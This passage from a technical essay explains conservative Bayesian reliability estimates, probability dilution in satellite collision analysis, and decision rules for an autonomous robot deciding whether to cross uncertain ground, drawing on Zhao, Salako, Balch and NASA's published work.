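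Designers who know more can narrow the range of t and give s a range as well, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) do in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*. Suppose the designers expect a wheel to break through the crust in 2% to 5% of crossings, and give that expectation the weight of 10 to 50 trials. If a wheel breaks through once in 20 crossings, the interval narrows to between 2.9% and 5.0%. If it breaks through four times in 20, the interval becomes 7.1% to 15%, more than twice as wide as the original. The interval widens because the data contradict what the designers expected, which is known as prior-data conflict, and this warns them that either the data or the expectation may be wrong. A single prior would have produced a compromise figure without this warning.

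### Finding the worst prior that fits a belief

Every prior in Walley's set still has a Dirichlet shape. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011 for safety-critical software, drops that assumption too. It has four steps:

1. The assessor states one or two beliefs about p, such as "I am 50% sure that failure is impossible" or "I am 90% sure that p is below one in 1,000".
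2. Every prior that agrees with those beliefs goes into the set, whatever its shape.
3. Bayes' rule updates each prior on the record.
4. The assessor uses the worst result.

The set contains infinitely many priors, but the assessor doesn't have to try them all. When the only stated belief is a probability θ that p is exactly 0, Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo proved that the worst prior puts all the remaining belief on a single failure rate, q. After n clean trials, the chance that the next one fails is then:

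(1 − θ) q (1 − q)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor only has to find the q that makes this as large as possible. For the crossing, suppose θ is 50% and n is 20:

| Failure rate q that gets the remaining 50% | Belief in q after 20 clean crossings | Chance that the next crossing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 0.45% |
| 3% | 35% | 1.06% |
| 6% | 22% | 1.35% |
| 10% | 11% | 1.08% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 0.23% |

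A very low failure rate adds little danger, and the clean record nearly rules out a very high one, which would almost certainly have caused a failure already. The worst rate is in between, at about 6%, which makes the chance of failure on the next crossing about 1.35%. Crossing has an expected value of 6.5 even under this worst prior, so the robot should cross.

For a robot that must update the figure while moving, Zhao and colleagues' 2018 paper gives a simpler ceiling that needs no search:

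(1 − θ) / [θ(n + 1)] × [n/(n + 1)]ⁿ

At the crossing this gives 1.8%, which is looser than 1.35% but still below break-even.

The method gives no useful bound without a stated belief. If θ is 0, the worst prior can place all its probability on a failure rate of 99.9%. Twenty clean crossings would then have a chance of one in 10⁶⁰, but they can't change a prior that allows no other rate. The upper bound stays at 100% however many clean crossings are recorded.

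Designers can also use a weaker belief than outright impossibility, but it limits how low the bound can go. If they are 50% sure that p is at most 1%, the worst case after 20 clean crossings is about 2.3%, still low enough to cross. But the worst prior now puts that 50% at exactly 1%, so no number of clean crossings can bring the bound below 1%. With a person under the slope, where break-even is one in 10,000, this belief could never justify a crossing.

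The worst prior also depends on the question. The prior that puts half its probability on p = 6% gives the highest chance of failure on the next crossing. But it gives a 22% chance that p is above the break-even point, while a prior that puts the same half just above 3.8% gives 31%. Zhao and colleagues (2020) warn that reusing a worst prior for a different question always gives an overly optimistic answer.

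### What could justify a belief that failure is impossible

A 50% belief that p is zero obeys Cromwell's rule, because a single loss would refute the hypothesis. Under this belief, the chance of losing the robot on the first crossing could still be as high as 50%. If p were simply set to zero, no evidence could correct it.

The hypothesis is plausible for simple software, because software fails from faults in its design and a short program may have none. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply it to the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which can be simple enough to contain no faults. They don't apply it to self-driving cars, because these rely on machine learning for a complex task.

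For the crossing, "p is zero" would have to describe a physical condition, such as the crust lying directly on bedrock. If a survey had found bedrock under half of all such crusts, the 50% would be a measured frequency. The belief would apply only to the risk of the ground giving way, since a motor can still fail on bedrock.

In the 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer could look at similar systems that passed the same checks, find what fraction turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use, and reduce that fraction to allow for doubts about the data. Even a long history can't distinguish a perfect system from one that fails extremely rarely, so for cars they prefer to use a belief that the failure rate is at or below a target. They also assume that the rate can't be lower than one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

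Designers can also work backwards to the amount of belief they need. After 20 clean crossings, the worst case falls below the break-even point of 3.8% if θ is above 17%. If a person is below the slope, θ has to be about 99.4%. It could not be that high if the analysis behind the belief had a 1% chance of being wrong, which earlier seemed reasonable for the crossing. A longer record reduces the belief required. With θ at 50%, about 2,800 clean crossings would bring the worst case to one in 10,000, compared with about 10,000 crossings under Laplace's rule.

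### Two simulated underwater robots

In a 2018 study, Zhao and colleagues tested these methods on an underwater robot that searches for a panel of valves and turns them. Sometimes the robot enters muddy water, where every step carries a small chance of catastrophic failure. They used conservative inference for the catastrophe and sets of Dirichlet priors for ordinary events, such as entering the mud, that happen often enough to be counted. The settings came from PANDORA, a project on underwater robots, but the missions were simulated.

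In the simulation, the true chance of catastrophe per step in muddy water was 1 in 100,000. The estimator's prior put a 90% probability on catastrophe being impossible, and after 49 missions its estimate was 3.2 in 100,000. For the next mission as a whole, the method put the chance of success between 85.7% and 96.1% and the chance of catastrophe between 0.08% and 0.16%.

The estimate for muddy water was safely above the true rate even though the 90% belief was false. But by the same formula, the estimate would fall below the true rate after about 4,000 steps without a catastrophe, and a robot with that true rate has a 96% chance of getting through that many steps without one. The method is conservative only among priors that agree with the stated belief, so it does not protect against a belief that is too optimistic.

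During the fiftieth mission, the bounds for ordinary events widened and then narrowed as data came in. Zhao and colleagues argue that the widening could also reveal a sensor that isn't detecting what it should. A robot that fails to notice muddy water will keep searching at the wrong speed and find nothing, so several of its estimates will conflict with the record at the same time.

In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) extended the method to events that happen at most once, including good ones such as finishing a difficult job. The assessor divides the possible rates into a few ranges and gives each a probability, and the method returns a lower bound as well as an upper one. In their simulation, a robot inspected six chains that moored floating wind turbines and decided which to clean. It cleaned as many as it could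 while keeping the chance of mission failure at or below 5% and staying within its remaining energy. For damage to a chain or to the robot, the designers were about 88% sure that the rate was no higher than roughly 10⁻⁸, and they put most of the remaining probability on rates up to about ten times higher.

The robot's attempts to clean the third chain show how it used the bounds. Before the first attempt, it had eight possible plans for that chain and those after it. All eight met both limits, so it chose the plan that cleaned the most chains. The attempt failed, leaving the robot with less energy and a lower estimate of its own reliability, and only seven plans still met the limits. After a second failure, five did. The third attempt succeeded. If the robot had kept failing, every plan that included cleaning the third chain could have broken a limit, and it would have moved on.

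In separate tests of the estimator, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and levelled off near the edge of the lowest stated range. The lower bound approached zero. A long mission without a catastrophe therefore couldn't bring the upper bound lower than the assessor's own beliefs allowed. Computing time was also a practical limit, because each remaining chain doubled the number of plans to check.

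### Road testing with a stated belief

The same kind of belief can change how many miles driverless cars must drive without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The RAND study put the figure at 275 million. Zhao and colleagues (2020) suppose that a company aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is already 90% sure that the company has succeeded, 69 million miles without a death are enough. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The same formula gives RAND's figure when the assessor is about 49% sure.

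The comparison changes after one death. A uniform prior then requires 1.15 billion miles to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, while conservative inference requires 3.88 billion, even with the 90% belief. Under the worst prior, the death could have come from a much more dangerous car, and ruling that out takes many more miles. However far the car drives, the assessor cannot show that it is safer than the company's target, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below that target.

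The study also considers software updates. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor was directly 90% confident that the old version met its target, but for the new version has only a belief about how it compares with the old one.

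If an assessor is 80% sure that the new version is as good as the old one, more clean miles in the old version reduce the miles the new one needs only up to a point. An extremely long record makes the assessor nearly certain that the old version is very safe, but the doubt about whether the new one is as good remains, so the new version then needs more miles.

### Trials that may not be independent

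All these results treat the trials as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) examine what happens if the assessor has some doubt about that. They add a second unknown, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If this is higher than the ordinary failure rate, both failures and successes come in clusters.

In one example, an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000 and wants to show that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000. If the demands are independent, each one the system handles without failure raises the assessor's confidence. If the assessor gives even a small probability to clustering, where successive demands tend to have the same result, confidence rises at first and then falls, even if the system never fails. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 independent demands should fail at some point in a million. If it doesn't, a better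 explanation may be that the demands are so alike that a system which passed the first was bound to pass the rest.

The fall doesn't happen if the assessor gives some probability to the system being perfect, because a perfect system explains an endless clean record equally well. But confidence still has a ceiling. If θ is the belief in perfection, φ the belief in clustering and b the limit the assessor wants to show, the ceiling is:

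θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ]

If the designers have a 50% belief that the ground can't give way and a 5% belief in clustering, with a limit of 3.8%, they could never be more than 91% sure that p is below break-even, however many clean crossings they recorded. Crossings in different seasons or on different patches would do more to reduce the 5% belief in clustering than further crossings in the same tracks.

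Oddly, a few isolated failures can eventually lead to more confidence than no failures would. For a system that can't be perfect, a single failure with long clean runs on either side is evidence that failures don't cluster, and given enough further successes, confidence can then approach certainty. But Salako and Zhao also find that each failure greatly increases the testing required.

The record may also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. They conclude that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A robot's designers should therefore record whether each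 radar error was a false alarm or a missed hole. This can be hard to establish, because a robot's safe return doesn't show whether going on would have been dangerous.

### Too wide, too slow and too dependent on the belief

A robot can't act on the interval from 0 to 4.8% alone. The interval contains the break-even point, so expected value favours crossing at the low end and the detour at the high end, and the designers need a further rule for choosing. The single figures of 2.4% and 4.5% don't resolve the doubt, since each depends on a prior that the designers can't defend. The interval at least shows that 20 crossings are too few and, for a given s, how many more would be enough.

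Slow learning is a more serious drawback. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) measures it by taking the uniform prior and keeping only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of failure rates. Showing a 99% chance that a system will handle its next 46 demands takes 4,602 failure-free demands under the full uniform prior, but 46,861 under the worst prior with the same three probabilities. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how each prior spreads probability within the ranges, which is the part an assessor is least able to justify.

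A single failure can have an even larger effect. If the designers have stated only a 50% belief that p is zero, and the twenty-first crossing fails, zero is ruled out and the remaining 50% of the prior can all lie at a failure rate of almost 100%. The bound jumps from 1.35% to nearly 100% despite 20 successes. Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find such results too conservative, and reply that they only reflect how little the assessor has said. Someone who thinks a rate near 100% is absurd can state a belief that excludes it, with evidence, and the bound will fall. This reply is logically sound, but it means designers should state their beliefs about high failure rates before a failure happens, when they have less reason to choose convenient ones.

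The result still depends on the stated belief. After 20 clean crossings, the worst case is 5.2% if θ is 10% and 0.19% if θ is 90%, so the belief can determine the decision as completely as the choice between Laplace and Jeffreys did. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify fewer test miles, though it accepts that the method offers a measurable way to use knowledge from earlier vehicles. The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million supports this conclusion, because the entire reduction comes from the 90% belief.

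Defenders can answer that one stated number is much easier to check than a whole curve. A reviewer can ask where the 50% came from and whether the true figure could be below 17%, but would struggle to ask anything comparable about the shape of a Jeffreys prior. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that how to support a belief strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars "remains an unsolved problem". The crossing is an easier case if only the robot is at risk, because a modest survey of the ground could support a belief of 17%.

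## Telling a low probability from a lack of data

A robot may compute the same low probability of disaster whether the danger is small or its data are too poor to show the danger. Satellite operators have argued about this since the early 2000s. They predict close approaches, called conjunctions, between a satellite and other objects, and move the satellite if the probability of a collision is too high. On SpaceX's Starlink satellites, software now makes that decision.

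### How the collision probability rises and falls

The calculation uses three lengths. D is the predicted distance between the two objects at their closest approach. S is the standard deviation of the error in that prediction, which for simplicity is the same in every direction. R is the combined radius of the two objects, so they collide if the true distance is R or less.

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) describes the standard method for calculating the probability of a collision. The objects pass each other so quickly that only the plane at right angles to their relative motion matters. The analyst uses a bell-shaped probability distribution in that plane, centred on the predicted position, with a width set by S. The probability of a collision is the share of the distribution that falls within a disc of radius R.

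If the predicted miss is five times the combined radius (D/R = 5), the results are:

| S/R | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 3.5 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.12% |
| 160 | 0.002% |

With a small S, the hill is narrow and hardly reaches the disc. As S grows, the hill spreads over the disc and the probability rises. After that it becomes so wide and flat that the disc covers only a tiny share of it, and the probability falls again. When S is several times R:

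Probability of collision ≈ (R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The first factor shrinks as S grows, while the second rises towards 1. Their product peaks at R²/(eD²), when S is about 0.71D. For D/R = 5, the peak is 1.5%, when S is about 3.5R.

The fall beyond the peak is called probability dilution. The computed probability drops because the data are worse, although the satellites are no safer. Balch and colleagues point out that the risk really would fall if S measured actual movement. If two satellites were certain to collide and one fired a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, a stronger push would make a collision less likely. The uncertainty in that case would be aleatory. Tracking error is epistemic, because worse data make the satellite's position less certain without changing its path.

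### The ceiling on a computed risk

For a given S and R, the computed probability is highest when the data predict a direct hit, with D = 0. The hill is then centred on the disc, and its height at a distance r from the centre is exp(−r²/2S²)/(2πS²). A thin ring at that distance has a circumference of 2πr, so it holds a share (r/S²) × exp(−r²/2S²) per unit of width. Adding up the rings from 0 to R gives:

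Highest possible probability = 1 − exp(−R²/2S²)

If the uncertainty in the satellites' positions (S) is ten times their size (R), the calculated probability of a collision can't exceed 0.5%. The analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. According to Balch and colleagues, ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are a few metres across and the uncertainty in their positions is usually hundreds of metres.

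The crossing can have the same problem. Suppose there is one hole, the robot will be lost if its path comes within 1 m of the hole's centre, and the map puts the hole exactly on the path. If the map's sideways error has a standard deviation of 1 m, the chance of losing the robot is 68% and crossing has an expected value of about −168. If the standard deviation is 25 m, the chance is 3.2%, just below the break-even point, and the expected value is 1.7. The robot's decision changes from "go round" to "cross" at a standard deviation of about 21 m, only because the map of the same hole is less accurate.

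### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a general result about probability. Suppose a method turns data into an ordinary probability density over a continuous range of possibilities, with no infinitely high peaks. Choose any level of belief below 100%, such as 99%, and any frequency below 100%, such as 99% of repetitions. Whatever the truth is, there will be a false statement that the method believes at least that strongly at least that often. This is the false confidence theorem, and its proof is short:

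1. Find a height that the density almost never exceeds, for example in no more than 1% of repetitions.
2. Draw a region around the true value that is so small that a density of that height could put only 1% of its probability inside.
3. Consider the statement "the true value is outside this region". It is false, but the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, so the method gives it a probability of at least 99%.

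The theorem is less alarming than its name suggests. Before a dart is thrown, anyone would be nearly certain that it will miss any given pinprick on the board, including the one it then hits. Balch and colleagues accept that nobody would normally ask about a region drawn around an unknown truth, but they are concerned that some practical questions have a similar form. Whether two satellites will collide, for example, depends on whether the true position is inside a region that is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The theorem doesn't show how badly a particular question is affected, so the analyst has to test that separately.

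### How many collisions a threshold misses

For satellites, the test is to assume that a collision is coming and calculate how often the tracking data would reveal it. Balch and colleagues do this for a collision probability threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, above which NASA treated a conjunction as high risk, according to a 2014 account of its practice. If the uncertainty (S) is 10 times the objects' combined radius (R), the calculated probability would exceed the threshold for 91% of head-on collisions. If it is 20 times the radius, the figure falls to 65%. Above a ratio of about 34, which is an uncertainty of about 170 m for a combined radius of 5 m, the probability would never exceed the threshold.

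A simple formula reproduces these figures. The computed probability is roughly the ceiling multiplied by exp(−D²/2S²). In a real head-on collision, tracking error alone makes the predicted miss larger than D with a probability of exp(−D²/2S²). The alarm therefore fails with a probability of:

Chance of missing a head-on collision ≈ threshold / ceiling

At S/R = 20, the ceiling is 0.125% and the threshold is 0.044%, so the alarm misses 35% of head-on collisions. Once the ceiling falls below the threshold, the alarm misses all of them. Balch and colleagues conclude that no single threshold can detect collisions equally reliably across conjunctions, because the ceiling depends on S, which varies from one conjunction to another.

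### Two rules that allow for poor data

In 2005, Salvatore Alfano proposed the maximum-probability rule, which replaces a diluted probability with the peak of the curve. The analyst keeps the predicted miss distance fixed, shrinks S until the probability stops rising, and compares that peak with the usual threshold.

Balch and colleagues favour the ellipse rule, which replaces the collision probability with a region that would contain the true position in, say, 95% of repetitions. The analyst moves the satellite if this region touches the collision disc. With equal errors in every direction, the region is a circle with a radius of 2.45S. It grows with the uncertainty, so poor data lead to more manoeuvres. In a stricter version, Balch and colleagues draw a region of four standard deviations around each satellite, which limits collisions to 0.227% of conjunctions over the long run.

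With D/R = 5 and the usual threshold of one in 10,000, the rules give these decisions:

| S/R | Ordinary rule | Maximum-probability rule | 95% ellipse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Move | Move | Stay |
| 3.5 | Move | Move | Move |
| 20 | Move | Move | Move |
| 160 | Stay | Move | Move |

The ordinary rule fails to trigger a response in the last row, where the data are worst. The 95% ellipse rule is the most lenient of the three in the first row, where the data are best, because it accepts a 5% error rate no matter how easy a manoeuvre would be.

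### NASA's case for staying put

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (2019), Hejduk, Snow and Newman reply for the NASA programme that protects the agency's satellites from collisions. They agree that a low, diluted probability does not show that a satellite is safe. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but nobody has checked. Their decision table gives "No Conclusion" for a low probability that comes from poor data.

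The disagreement is about what to do then. Hejduk and colleagues argue that the default should be not to manoeuvre, so that operators need positive evidence of danger before they move a satellite. They give several reasons:

- A manoeuvre has its own risks. A thruster can stick, another part can fail, and the satellite may collect no scientific data until it is back in its normal orbit.
- Operators already accept a much larger risk that they can't see. Hejduk and colleagues cite an estimate of about 500,000 pieces of debris at least 1 cm across, a size that would end most missions. The catalogue listed about 22,000 objects, so about 95% of possible collisions would come without any warning.
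- A new radar, the US Air Force's Space Fence, was expected to increase the catalogue three to ten times. Many of the new objects would be poorly tracked. Operators had been living with these objects all along, and detecting them would not make them more dangerous.

NASA's principle is to take "prudent measures, at reasonable cost", without placing an undue burden on missions. To measure the burden, Hejduk and colleagues examined about 11,000 conjunctions of 12 NASA satellites from 2017 and 2018. They concentrated on those with diluted probabilities and counted the manoeuvres each rule would have required:

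| Time before closest approach | Ordinary rule | Maximum-probability rule | 95% ellipse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

One day ahead, the maximum-probability rule more than doubles the number of manoeuvres and the ellipse rule multiplies it by ten. More than half of all manoeuvres come from conjunctions with good data, so the maximum-probability rule would increase NASA's total by only about 60%. Hejduk and colleagues thought operators might manage that increase at the time, but not once the catalogue grew. They considered the ellipse rule unworkable in either case, and recommended treating a diluted probability like any other.

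The roughly 300 additional manoeuvres under the ellipse rule would probably have prevented very little. Each of those conjunctions had a computed collision probability below one in 10,000, so if those probabilities were right, the expected number of collisions among all of them was less than 0.03.

Balch and colleagues answer that NASA's position encourages "an ill-advised tolerance to blind risk". They accept that, with current tracking, it may not be possible to keep both collisions and manoeuvres rare, but they object to a measure that doesn't distinguish ambiguous cases from safe ones. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Hejduk and colleagues worked for the programme that would have to carry out the extra manoeuvres, and Balch's company had developed a rival method of calculating risk, which it was keeping secret.

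The comparison with unseen debris is NASA's weakest argument. Operators accept the risk from fragments that no radar detects because they can't avoid them, but they can track a known object again or move out of its way. Whether to accept the risk from a known object therefore depends on the downsides of more tracking or a manoeuvre. The argument about the risks of manoeuvring is stronger, particularly because dodging a badly tracked object takes a large move. For a predicted direct hit with S/R = 20, the satellite has to shift its predicted position by about 45 times R to bring the collision probability below one in 10,000.

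NASA's default doesn't carry over directly to the crossing, because a satellite that does nothing stays on its course, while a robot that does nothing stands still. The unusual and risky action is a manoeuvre for the satellite, and going forward for a robot at the edge of doubtful ground. Requiring positive evidence before that action would therefore leave the satellite on its course but stop the robot from going onto the crust.

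### Can a diluted probability be correct?

A Bayesian can accept every figure so far and still say that the low probability is right. Suppose operators collected 10,000 conjunctions in which the data predicted a direct hit with S/R = 20. If the true positions were spread as the calculation assumes, only 12 or 13 of these would end in a collision. This is compatible with an alarm that misses 35% of collisions, because the detection rate is the chance of an alarm given a collision, whereas the computed probability is the chance of a collision given the data. These two kinds of probability also differed for the ground radar, which raised an alarm over 95% of holes, although the chance of a hole after an alarm was only 22.7%.

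On this view, the mistake is to assume that a low probability is low enough to ignore. If a collision is a million times as bad as a manoeuvre, the break-even probability is about one in a million, and even the diluted 0.002% in the first table is 20 times that. A low probability can also justify more tracking, because a new measurement might reveal an impending collision in time to avoid it.

The reply depends on the prior. The standard calculation in effect assumes that, before tracking, every position of one object relative to the other was equally likely. Balch and colleagues object that nobody has measured how often satellites are on collision courses in a way that would supply a prior for each conjunction. Without one, they argue, a Bayesian calculation can't guarantee any particular rate of collisions. Equal likelihood seems a reasonable assumption for two unrelated objects over a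 few kilometres of mostly empty space. It would be a poor one for a satellite sent to inspect another. The robot's designers would likewise need to ask whether its route crosses the kind of ground where holes form.

Statisticians also disagree about whether dilution and false confidence are the same problem. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) treats dilution as a special case of false confidence. Balch and colleagues likewise call it a symptom of false confidence, and conclude that the way to fix it is to drop the rule that degrees of belief in a collision and in no collision must add up to 1. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder proposed another method, the confidence distribution, in *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2020). *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) develops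 that method further.

To use a confidence distribution, the analyst supposes that the objects just touch, at a true distance of R, and calculates how often tracking errors would then produce a measured distance at least as large as the one observed. The data are evidence against a collision if this frequency is very small, but not if it is large. In an example from the 2025 paper, the measured distance is 1, R is 2 and S is 100. The ordinary probability of a collision rounds to zero, even though the measured distance is inside the collision disc. The confidence in a collision rounds to 100%.

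The confidence distribution still adds up to 1, but it avoids dilution because it can place some confidence on a distance of exactly zero. The false confidence theorem doesn't apply to it, because the proof requires a density without infinite peaks. The 2025 paper also shows that the belief functions Balch and colleagues recommend can be diluted if they start from the ordinary Bayesian probabilities. It concludes that dilution and false confidence are separate problems, and that a method only needs to avoid false confidence about the operator's question.

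The paper also objects that if two satellites are going to graze each other, a belief function assigns zero belief to a collision half the time. This is a good reason not to act on belief alone, but it doesn't count against the ellipse rule, under which the satellite moves whenever the data don't rule out a collision.

In April 2025, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues presented a different test in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, with Hejduk, the first author of NASA's reply, as a co-author. They estimate the miss distance directly and calculate a significance probability, which stays high until the data clearly show that the objects will miss. They prove that it is never lower than the computed collision probability. With equal errors in every direction and D/R = 5, the significance probability is 0.6% at S/R = 1.6 and 13%, 42% and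 49% at the three larger values, so it keeps rising where the collision probability falls.

Elkantassi and colleagues compared the two measures on NASA's records of 76,225 close encounters. At a threshold of one in 10,000, the collision probability flagged 315 of them. At the same threshold, the significance probability flagged all of these and 11,261 more. With its threshold raised to one in ten, it flagged 5,246 but left out 79 of the 315. None of the encounters ended in a collision, so the records can't show which measure would have given better warning.

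Neither the significance probability nor the confidence in a collision can replace p in an expected-value calculation. For D/R = 5 and S/R = 160, the ordinary probability is 0.002%, the significance probability is 49% and the confidence in a collision is 99.95%. A robot that multiplied either of the two larger figures by the loss from a collision would move away from almost every badly tracked object. Both figures measure how well the data rule out a collision, and data this poor hardly rule it out at all. Acting on them also has a drawback similar to that of the ellipse rule. When S is much larger than R, a robot that moves unless the confidence in a collision is below 5% will move whenever D is less than about 2.45S, which is almost exactly the 95% ellipse rule.

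### Starlink's lower threshold

SpaceX still uses the ordinary collision probability for its Starlink satellites, but with a much lower threshold for manoeuvring. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that the satellites manoeuvre when the probability is above 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of one in 10,000. It also uses "additional miss-distance-based criteria", which the filing doesn't specify. The satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026.

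The formula for missed collisions shows what the lower threshold achieves:

| S/R | Ceiling | Head-on collisions detected at 4.4 in 10,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 91% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 65% | 92% | 99.98% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0 | 0 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005% | 0 | 0 | 40% |

The ceiling falls below one in 10,000 when S/R reaches about 71, and below 3 in 10 million when S/R reaches about 1,290. For a combined radius of 5 m, these ratios correspond to uncertainties of about 350 m and 6.5 km. Balch and colleagues called small thresholds an unproductive strategy, and their figures support this for a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000. At Starlink's threshold, the blind spot remains only for objects whose positions are uncertain by kilometres.

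In practice, the low threshold works much like an ellipse rule. At S/R = 20, a Starlink satellite reaches its threshold whenever the predicted miss distance is less than about 4.1S, so it keeps about four standard deviations away from a possible collision. The burden is also similar. SpaceX reports about 36 manoeuvres per satellite per year for its first generation and 46 for its second. NASA would probably consider this too much for a scientific satellite that has to stop observing for each manoeuvre.

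Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, quotes Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an international association for space safety, as saying that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" because their predicted paths are so uncertain. Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham, also quoted in the article, is more concerned about the risk that remains after each manoeuvre. He estimates that a manoeuvre lowers the chance of a collision to about one in a million, and expects Starlink to reach a total of a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If each left an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one collision would be about 63%.

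### Would better data raise the figure?

Before relying on a low probability, designers should ask whether better data could raise it above the break-even point. The maximum-probability rule is a quick way to check. Hejduk and colleagues give two examples from NASA's archive. In the first, the computed probability was 6.3 in a billion, and shrinking the uncertainty could raise it to at most 4.6 in a million. In the second, it could rise from 6.9 in 10 million to 4.6 in 10,000. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the low probability is good evidence of safety only in the first case. At Starlink's lower threshold, the first case would fail the check too, and the second would already have triggered a manoeuvre.

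This check keeps the predicted miss distance fixed, but Hejduk and colleagues note that new tracking usually changes it. A second check avoids this problem by assuming that the robot is heading for the hole and testing whether its present data could produce a probability above the break-even point. With a map error of 25 m, the highest probability it can compute is 3.2%, even when the map shows the hole directly ahead. The break-even point is 3.8%, so the robot would cross wherever the map showed the hole, and its decision to cross is no evidence of where the hole is.

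Both checks also need an accurate value of S. SpaceX complains that some operators publish unrealistically small errors for their satellites' positions. If D/R is 5 and the true S/R is 3.5, the probability of a collision is 1.5%. If an operator reports an S/R of 1, the calculated probability falls to about 0.001% and appears to be based on excellent data. The designers should therefore compare past predictions with what happened, and increase S if the errors were larger than claimed.

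Better data won't raise the robot's 3.2% estimate on average. If the estimate is correct, a perfect survey has a 3.2% chance of showing that the hole is in the robot's path and a 96.8% chance of showing that it isn't. If the 3.2% came instead from random wheel slip over thoroughly tested ground, another survey would leave it at about 3.2%. The expected value of crossing is about 1.7 in both cases, but only in the first could the robot avoid the loss by surveying the ground first.

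## Choosing a decision rule

Once the designers have an estimate of p, or an interval for it, they need a rule for choosing an action. After 20 clean crossings, a prior worth one imaginary trial gave an estimate of 2.4% or an interval of 0 to 4.8%, and a prior worth two gave 4.5% or 0 to 9.1%. Common decision rules can lead to different actions even from the same figures.

### Seven rules and their verdicts

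- **Expected value:** take the act with the highest average value.
- **Chance constraint:** put a cap on the probability of failure. Among the acts that meet the cap, take the one that is best if nothing goes wrong.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** take the act with the lowest average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, here 5%.
- **Maximin:** compare the worst outcome of each act and ignore the probabilities.
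- **Worst-case expected value:** calculate each act's expected value under every prior in the set, and compare the lowest results.
- **Minimax regret:** an act's regret under a prior is how far its expected value falls short of the best act's. Take the act whose largest regret is smallest.
- **Permissive rule:** allow any act that has the highest expected value under at least one prior in the set.

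| Rule | Prior worth one trial (2.4%, or 0 to 4.8%) | Prior worth two trials (4.5%, or 0 to 9.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Cross (3.8 against 0) | Detour (−1.8 against 0) |
| Chance constraint, 5% cap | Cross | Cross |
| Chance constraint, 1% cap | Detour | Detour |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Detour (loss of 114 against 0) | Detour (loss of 226 against 0) |
| Maximin | Detour (−250 against 0) | Detour (−250 against 0) |
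| Worst-case expected value | Detour (−2.4 against 0) | Detour (−13.6 against 0) |
| Minimax regret | Cross (regret of 2.4 against 10) | Detour (regret of 13.6 against 10) |
| Permissive rule | Either | Either |

The first figure in each pair is for crossing. Expected value, the chance constraint and CVaR use the single estimate, while worst-case expected value, minimax regret and the permissive rule use the interval.

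### Caps and tail averages

A chance constraint caps the probability of failure but, unlike expected value, ignores how bad the failure would be. With a 5% cap, the robot crosses at an estimated risk of 4.5% whether the loss would be 250 or 100,000. The designers can avoid this by setting the cap at the break-even probability, which makes the rule give the same answer as expected value at this crossing.

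They also have to decide whether the cap covers each crossing or the whole mission. If the chance of losing the robot really is 4.5% on each crossing, ten crossings in a row would each pass a 5% cap, but the chance of losing the robot on one of them would be 37%. A cap on the whole mission would prevent this.

CVaR does take the size of the loss into account. Out of 1,000 crossings at a risk of 4.5%, the worst 5% are 50 crossings. On average, about 45.5 of these lose the robot and the other 4.5 succeed, so the average loss is (45.5 × 250 − 4.5 × 10)/50, or about 226. For any p below 5%, the general formula is:

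CVaR of crossing = 260 × (p/0.05) − 10

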